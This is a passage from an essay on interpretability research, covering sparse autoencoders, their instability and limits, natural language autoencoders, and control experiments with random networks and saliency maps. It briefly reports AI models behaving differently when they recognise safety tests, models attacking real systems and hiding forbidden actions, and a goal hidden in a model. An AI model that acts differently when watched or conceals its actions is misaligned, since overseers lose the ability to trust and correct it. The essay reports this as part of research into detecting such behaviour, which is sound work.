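The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. In the simplest version, R(z) is the sum of the numbers in z, and α sets its weight. Researchers need a penalty because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. They chose this one because the superposition hypothesis assumes sparse features.

The penalty also settles in advance the question the programme was supposed to investigate. Under this loss, a feature is any direction that helps rebuild activations at a low penalty. The experimenter sets the maximum number of features by choosing F, and the penalty for using one by choosing α. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest numbers in z. Gerasimov and colleagues set K to 64 in their main experiment, so their SAEs have 64 active features at every position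 of every text, whatever its content.

### From 512 entries to 34 million

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic started with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, many of which were far easier to interpret than the neurons. One entry fired on Arabic script, for example, and another on DNA sequences.

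A year later, Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. One entry fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. When they set its value far above normal, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) released more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million entries. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 family, with over a trillion parameters in total.

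This work answered one question well. In 2023 nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would still work on a large commercial model, and they did. But everyone could have said beforehand what success and failure would look like, so people had been ignorant rather than confused.

The list of features was less successful. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Yet about 65% of that dictionary's entries never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

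### Entries that split and entries that swallow

Bricken and colleagues had already found in the one-layer model that a single entry in a small dictionary can correspond to several in a larger one. The 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale, where one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

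Williams and colleagues cite this feature splitting as an argument against the idea of One True Decomposition. Someone who believes in a true set of features can reply that the small dictionary just combined eleven of them into one. Both sides would expect a dictionary of 300 million entries to contain even more San Francisco features.

David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a second problem by studying spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. They looked for the entries that represent a word's first letter. An entry that seemed to mean "starts with L" would fail to activate on certain words that start with L, because a more specific entry activated instead. They called this absorption. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, the more specific entry is the one for "lion".

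The loss explains why this happens. Suppose a model's stream has two numbers, of which the first records "starts with L" and the second records "lion". The stream is (1, 0) at "lamp" and (1, 1) at "lion". Dictionary A contains the two directions the model really uses, and dictionary B contains a blend of them:

| | Entries | Values in z at "lamp" | Values in z at "lion" | Penalty at "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
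| Dictionary A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2α |
| Dictionary B | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41α |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly, and both have the same penalty on "lamp". B's penalty is lower on "lion", so training moves towards B. Its first entry looks like "starts with L" if checked only on "lamp", "ladder" and "loaf", but it doesn't activate on "lion". The direction (0, 1), which the model uses by assumption, isn't in B. Adding entries would not help, because it would make room for more blends like this.

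Changing the loss does help. Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries, in which the first few entries have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This forces the general entries to stay general. These "Matryoshka" SAEs showed less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. The improvement came from a judgement that a good dictionary should contain broad concepts as well as narrow ones.

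### The same data, a different dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) made the underlying assumption testable by specifying when a set of entries would count as a model's basic units. The set should be unique and complete, and no entry should be a compound of others.

Researchers inserted entries from a large SAE dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had left something out. Others only represented in finer detail what it already contained. The researchers also trained a small SAE on the dictionary itself, treating each entry's direction as if it were an activation. This split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An entry that looks like a natural unit can therefore still be a compound, and a larger dictionary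 may just contain more compounds.

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other. They counted an entry as shared if matching by the weights for reading and matching by the weights for writing both gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

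The two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries when trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, with 32,768 entries. They shared 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 entries. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. Someone who had trained only an SAE without this entry would not have known it was missing.

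*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), by Dan Braun and colleagues, had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, after comparing two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that such studies used smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE, which they also found to be more stable. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, but adding entries reduced it, and they write that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Thermometers improved because different instruments came to agree, but here one team using one method got less agreement as the dictionaries grew.

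Gerasimov and colleagues then ran far more seeds, training 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2. For every entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match. The average was about 75%, but few entries were near the average. Many appeared in nearly every dictionary and a smaller group appeared in almost none, a pattern that comparing only two SAEs could not have revealed.

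The unstable entries fired less often, on 0.18% of positions against 0.44% for stable ones. Their automatic explanations mentioned a "substring" 38.9% of the time, against 11.3% for stable ones. Switching off unstable entries also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many of them to make up for their rarity.

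The unstable entries were reproducible as a group, so they were not simply noise. Those from one seed spanned nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, and this region had fewer dimensions than the one the stable entries spanned. The SAEs differed in which directions they used to represent the region. This can happen, for example, if a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Three entries pointing 120° apart can reconstruct every point on the circle, and they do so equally well if all three are rotated by 20°, so the starting weights determine which three the SAE learns.

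After this experiment, one can answer "Are these features real?" by saying that the region is a property of the model, while the axes depend on the training run. The question had seemed to need a yes or no for each dictionary entry. Repetition mattered more here than anywhere else in the programme, because two seeds are too few to estimate how often an entry reappears. But 96 dictionaries would have given only a more exact estimate of that rate if Gerasimov and colleagues hadn't also thought to compare regions.

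### What the dictionaries leave over

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and researchers can measure how much this worsens a model's performance by feeding the rebuilt version back into the model. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) complained that people outside the field had no idea how large the drop in performance was. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually left a model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through SAE features requires inserting several SAEs. He argued that papers obscured the problem by reporting the loss on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

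Gao agreed with most of this and added that people should also judge an SAE by how well they can explain when its entries fire. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly and that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". This exchange took place two months after Anthropic announced its dictionary of 34 million entries.

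Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark (2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of an SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation, and that larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. These patterns suggest that the error is not just rare features that the SAE had no room to represent.

Engels and other colleagues also found features that no single dictionary entry could capture. They grouped entries that pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order on a circle. When they moved an activation round the circle in larger models, the answers to questions such as "What is two days after Monday?" changed to match. These circles resemble the ones in the small networks that learned modular addition. An SAE covers such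 a circle with several separate entries, so someone counting features has to decide whether a week is one feature or seven. SAEs still helped to reveal this limitation, since the researchers found the circles by searching an SAE's dictionary.

### Simple methods win

In 2025, several groups shifted from asking whether SAE features were the right units to testing whether they were useful. In March, DeepMind's team reported a test on detecting harmful requests. They had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to ignore irrelevant cues and therefore work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. But the ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar data, while the SAE classifiers did well on data like their training examples and clearly worse on unfamiliar data.

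Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets, under conditions that ought to have favoured SAEs: few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE-based probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2025), tested whether methods could detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. The best detector was a direction computed by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The best steering method was prompting. SAEs were not competitive at either task, although Dana Arad and colleagues later narrowed the gap in steering by choosing entries for their effect on the output, regardless of which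 inputs activate them.

These results are clearer evidence about how useful SAEs are than about what features models have. If a model had a single unit for "harmful request" and the SAE had found it, the SAE's entry for it should have worked about as well as a probe. It didn't, so the SAE may have missed the unit, or "harmful request" may be a concept that we use and the model doesn't.

Defenders of SAEs replied that this was the wrong comparison. Training a probe for harmful requests takes labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of harmful requests, whereas an SAE needs no labels. Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. DeepMind's researchers accept that SAEs are useful for discovery. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) credit them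 with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, extracting a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and revealing that models plan ahead.

Anthropic continued to use SAEs to investigate worrying transcripts, but complained in its notes of June 2026 that even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Researchers in its fellowship programme tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned arithmetic and digits, while the most active feature of the new one concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-level features as a description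 of a turn 77% of the time, but the ordinary features were better for picking the turn out of ten, with 95% accuracy against 74%. Which SAE has the better features therefore depends on what they are used for, much as Williams and colleagues would expect.

### Two laboratories change course

By March 2025, DeepMind's team had made SAEs a lower priority, and that December it explained its wider change of direction. The team had taken up SAEs because they might give an interpretable description of any activation. In the explanation, Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, "we do not feel like we actually learned that much either way". The team spent 2024 trying to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error and succeeded, but nobody could say what a lower error meant if it wasn't zero, or how low it needed to be.

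Researchers can make measurable progress on a confused question without noticing the confusion. The team had a precise number and could improve it month after month, but no value it was likely to reach would have shown whether the idea was sound. They now recommend "proxy tasks", objective tests on which success would change one's mind about progress towards the final goal. One of their examples comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in safety tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simple direction, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

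Proxy tasks support the claim that building a test sharpens a vague idea, provided that the test can fail. But they also replace the original question with a different one. The team learned that SAE probes generalise poorly, but learned much less about whether a model has a natural set of features. Some readers objected on these grounds. One commenter wrote that the most important breakthroughs almost never come with a plan for their use, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have done if they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The team says that part of the field should continue curiosity-driven work, and that it cannot rule out success for more ambitious aims.

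Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the old agenda as decomposing models into interpretable components and working out how these interact. The new one favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Most of his reasons for the change are unrelated to SAEs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. But Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get.

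Urgent work at least partly overtook the programme at Anthropic. This fits DeepMind less well, because its team had lost confidence in SAEs before it wrote about new opportunities. "Stalled" isn't quite right for either lab, since DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as its explanation and Anthropic was still designing new SAEs in 2026.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, draws the harshest conclusion. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that networks are complex systems like the weather, and that nobody should expect to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. He wants the field scaled down, and thinks strategists should assume that it will not work out. He recommends working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons. The later Sonnet 4.5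 audit counts partly against his view, because interpretability researchers rescued a safety test, and partly for it, because their method was close to the one he prefers.

The programme can be credited with refuting the assumption that a large enough SAE will find *the* features of a model, but it didn't settle whether a model has such features. In the example of "lamp" and "lion", the model has exactly two features by construction, and the loss still leads to the wrong dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar failure with artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional region. Their SAEs recovered the region but not the features. An SAE's failure to find a unique set is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Sensible-looking entries are also an unreliable sign that an SAE has found a model's features, because Thomas Heap and colleagues got plausible explanations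 from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. Some researchers who still want a model's own units now decompose the weights instead of the activations, and others have returned to single neurons, as testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

Scale contributed surprisingly little to these findings. Splitting was visible in a model with 512 neurons. Paulo and Belrose did most of their work on a model with 160 million parameters, and Gerasimov and colleagues did their main experiment on GPT-2. Their tests required SAEs of several sizes to compare, but not one with 34 million entries. Someone also had to work out what would have to be true if the entries were real units, which training a bigger dictionary does not require.

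### Descriptions instead of dictionaries

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that does not use a list of features. Kantamneni, who had led the study of 113 datasets, was among them. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) passes an activation through a bottleneck and then reconstructs it, but the bottleneck is a few paragraphs of English.

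1. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training improves the reconstructor's guesses, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

The trained autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Researchers don't have to settle on a single dictionary size, and San Francisco can be represented by one feature in one dictionary and eleven in another.

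But this method also relies on an assumption about what an activation contains. Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be readable, and training from scratch produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbaliser to reproduce Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised it for moving too far from that starting point. This assumes that an activation holds the sort of thing one would put in a summary, much as experimenters who use an SAE assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions.

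The descriptions have still been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before the model replied, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The steering worked about half the time, and the new line typically ended in "mouse" or "house".

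The descriptions also contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could study such errors because anyone can check a claim about a text against the text itself. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur from one token to the next. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference wasn't reliable enough to test individual claims.

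A claim about what the model believes can't be checked against a text. The researchers wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested when it didn't say so. They reasoned that descriptions mentioning a test should be more common in safety tests than in real use, and should become rarer when they made a test more realistic. Both predictions held, but they would also hold if the activations represented only that a text resembles a test, which a model could represent without believing that it is being tested.

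## Control experiments: random networks and systems with known answers

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analysed the scan with the standard methods of the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The mistake was statistical. A scan divides a brain into thousands of small volumes. If researchers test 10,000 of them using a threshold that each has a 1% chance of passing without any real effect, about 100 will pass even when there is no brain activity to find.

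The salmon study was a control experiment that tested a method on a subject with nothing to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect published cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They also ran a small experiment of their own, in which they replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

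Unlike a dead fish, a random network carries information about its input. It turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different arbitrary lists of numbers, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe's success is real, but it is a mistake to attribute it to something the network learned.

Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with many random ones, and not just with guessing. If B is the number of random networks, the estimated probability of getting such a good result from a random network is

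p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

The test used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A finding passes the usual 5% threshold only if the trained network beats all 20, so a single random network that does well by chance can make a real finding fail. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers.

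### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, sets negative values to zero at each ReLU while computing the gradient, which gives much cleaner pictures. People often judged these maps by eye, and a map that outlined the bird looked right.

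In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produces the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

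Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random. Some other methods fell in between. One that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The multiplication keeps the shape of the image visible. A black pixel has the value 0, so its importance is 0 in any network, and a white digit on a black background remains visible whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

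The result of this check depends on the images used. In a photograph of a single bird, almost any map will mark the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the object each network needed, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed a version of the test it had failed in 2018. For most images, however, nobody knows what the correct map would be.

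### Dictionaries for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word was represented differently each time it appeared.

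They scored 100 entries from each SAE. A language model read texts on which an entry fired and wrote an explanation, then used the explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other texts. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for noise were close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues tried a random network in 2023, but the scores for their one-layer transformer differed between the trained and random versions, so the control revealed the problem only when it was repeated on larger models.

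Part of the explanation may be simple algebra. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where, as in an SAE, the columns of D are feature directions and z is mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but z is as sparse as before, and an SAE can be used to look for it just as well. The sparsity comes from the text, since most words are absent from most passages. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a nonlinear step make their input sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

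The dictionaries differed in a way the scores did not capture. In random models, entries tended to fire on one token or a handful of tokens at every depth. In trained models, they fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. An entry that fires only on "Tuesday" gets a high score because it is easy to explain. The researchers claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have found something the model learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They suggest measuring how abstract entries are, and offer the spread over tokens as a first, indirect measure, though this does not define a feature.

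### A chip that engineers understand

Researchers use random networks to test whether a method finds things that aren't there. They can also test whether it finds what is there by applying it to a system that somebody already understands. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She discovers that the video card is necessary for video but still doesn't know how a computer works.

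Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, questioned the popular belief that neuroscience is mainly short of data. Even with larger data sets, they argued, nobody could check whether the insights drawn from them were correct. They therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to a system whose workings are known, a simulated 6502, which is a 1970s chip that ran early video games. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, some losses stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. Each transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, on which that game happened to depend, but a neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might report a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The methods found real structure in the data but didn't show how the chip processes information.

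This is the most direct evidence against the view that access and more experiments are enough, because Jonas and Kording had perfect access and could run any experiment. It counts less against interpretability as a whole, because researchers studying modular addition networks guessed an algorithm and tested it in detail, which goes well beyond listing which parts are necessary for which behaviour.

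### A pathway the network does not use

People usually trust interventions more than probes. In activation patching, researchers save part of a network's activations on one input and insert them while it runs on another. If the output changes to suit the first input, they conclude that this part carries the relevant information. A finer version replaces the activation along a single direction only. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with one input, three hidden units and one output:

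h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and h₂ is zero for every input, though it would affect the output if it were not. Suppose x is 1, and researchers patch in the value from a run where x was 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run where x was 5, even though h₃ has not changed. The patch produced it by turning a difference in h₁ into activity in h₂, a pathway the network never uses on its own.

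Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that repeat one of two names, such as "After Mary and John arrived, John gave the milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP layer between them contributes little. The team searched for a direction that would make the model prefer "John". A reduction of 100% in the table means the model no longer prefers either name.

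| What they patched | Reduction in preference for "Mary" | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part the relevant heads do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the MLP layer comes from a part that has no influence by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly *strengthens* the right answer. Even with random weights in the layer, it was still possible to find a direction that worked, and its effect was stronger. The direction in the residual stream holds up much better.

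Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, replied within two months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reproduced the main pattern, flipping about 4% of predictions in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They interpreted the 4% as a failure to find anything, and so saw no illusion to explain. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters because several components often contribute to the same task, and three shifts of this size would together change the answer.

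Wu and colleagues also used the three-unit network to argue against its inventors. Only changes along (0, 2, 1) affect the network's output. The direction of h₃ carries the signal, but keeping only the part of it that lies along (0, 2, 1) gives a patched output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, h₃ is an illusion too. The misleading direction gives 2.6, so the test reduces the effect of the faithful direction more. Rescaling the remaining part to length one, as the original team did, makes both outputs 5. Neither version of the test separates the two directions in this network. However, a network with a single output is an extreme case, and in GPT-2 the test did separate the two directions in the table.

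Here a control experiment exposed a conceptual confusion but did not remove it. The teams agree on most of the numbers but disagree about how to interpret them. Wu and colleagues see facts about how the network represents things, while Makelov and colleagues see an artefact. Makelov and colleagues concede that it is hard to define a "ground truth" explanation, and that the misleading direction would take the role of h₃ if different axes were chosen for the hidden units. Their case depends on treating attention heads and MLP layers as a network's natural parts, and on it being unlikely that every MLP layer in between holds strong signals that happen to cancel.

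### What people did with the results

Controls are easy to run, since a random network needs no training, and they corrected beliefs that ordinary use of the methods would have kept reinforcing. For example, more saliency maps of trained networks would only have produced more outlines of birds. But somebody has to think of the control, which took about four years for guided backpropagation and eight months for the direction-finding method tested on GPT-2.

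The saliency literature did not shrink after the failures of 2018. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 18% concerned saliency maps and similar methods. Across all topics, 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Of 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed, 24 used saliency-type methods, spread over 16 techniques, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

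Some of this growth was reasonable, because plain gradients had passed the check. Researchers also adopted the check itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that locate objects, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each applied it to the method it introduced. The check is now routine. It rules out maps that ignore the network but leaves "importance" as vague as before. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another, because the tests measure different things.

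They also reject the hope that building more methods will eventually produce good foundations, as theory followed practice in deep learning. Deep learning had a clear signal of progress in predictive accuracy, they argue, but explainability has none, so further methods are "more likely to compound the existing confusion than to resolve it". They are criticising tools for users and exempt research that studies networks for the sake of science, though the SAE programme also lacked a clear signal of progress.

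### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". Their fuller remedy is to treat an explanation the way a statistician treats an estimate, as something inferred from limited data, with a stated uncertainty, and compared with stated alternatives. Researchers would first have to specify three things: the questions an explanation should answer, the forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error

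L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. One question might be what the model will output if someone sets a certain neuron to zero. If a network has two pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, an explanation that mentions only the first may do as well as one that mentions only the second. More data of the same kind will not break the tie, and an honest report would give both.

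This would make disputes like the one over GPT-2 easier to state but would not settle them, because the framework leaves the three choices to the researcher, who would still have to decide whether patching a layer and patching a direction inside it deserve equal weight. The LessWrong post *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective 3* makes a similar point, drawing on the statistician David Freedman's argument that no statistical technique replaces knowing whether your variables mean what you think they mean. Freedman's model researcher was John Snow, who went door to door in 1854 to find out which company supplied each household's water, and so showed that cholera spreads through water. Similarly, a random baseline can show that an SAE entry labelled "deception" is no better than one from an untrained model, but someone has to read the texts on which the entry fires to learn what it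 does respond to.

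## Mathematical results that settled or reframed questions

In networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation, two or more explanations usually fit all the evidence equally well.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

The logical operation XOR takes two bits, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The table describes an invented network that computes it with four hidden neurons. An output above 0.25 counts as 1.

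| A, B | n₁ = A + B | n₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1) | n₃ = ReLU(A − B) | n₄ = ReLU(B − A) | Output = ½n₁ − n₂ + ½n₃ + ½n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons n₁ and n₂ still give the right answers after n₃ and n₄ are deleted, by computing "A or B, but not both". The other pair is also enough on its own, by computing "A without B, or B without A". In total, 6 of the 16 possible sets of neurons reproduce XOR. A single neuron can also be labelled in more than one way. n₁ is an OR gate if a value of 1 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 counts. Both labels are consistent with the rest of the network when all four neurons are in place.

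Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can determine a single value for it. The sum of two numbers doesn't identify either number, however precisely the sum is measured. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a team in Grenoble tested whether interpretability's usual criteria identify an explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit within it as a separate network. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had on average 535.8 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

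The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that might hold their intermediate results. They tested each candidate by activation patching, checking whether the output matched the algorithm's prediction. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer interpretations, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one interpretation either. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

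A researcher normally finds one circuit, tests it and reports that it passes. Thousands of such reports would not reveal that many different circuits can pass the same test, because each report would look like a success. The Grenoble team's list comes from an experiment, but it works like a counterexample in mathematics, since a single network is enough to refute the belief that an explanation that passes must be the only one.

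Better tests remove some of the ambiguity. In the four-neuron network, deleting n₁ alone does no harm, so the network can't depend only on n₁ and n₂. The team recommends that researchers justify what they leave out of an explanation as well as what they put in. This would not settle whether n₁ is OR or AND. The team also allows that explanations may not need to be unique, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues are more worried in their comparison with the dead salmon. They argue that a statistical correction was enough to fix the brain scans, but that no such correction will help when a complete record of a network's computation fits several explanations.

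### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. They seldom expect each step to have its own neuron, so they look for an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers in which the algorithm's variables have separate places. They replace one variable with its value from another input, convert the numbers back into activations and let the network finish. If the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, they conclude that the network implements it. Most researchers who use this method allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

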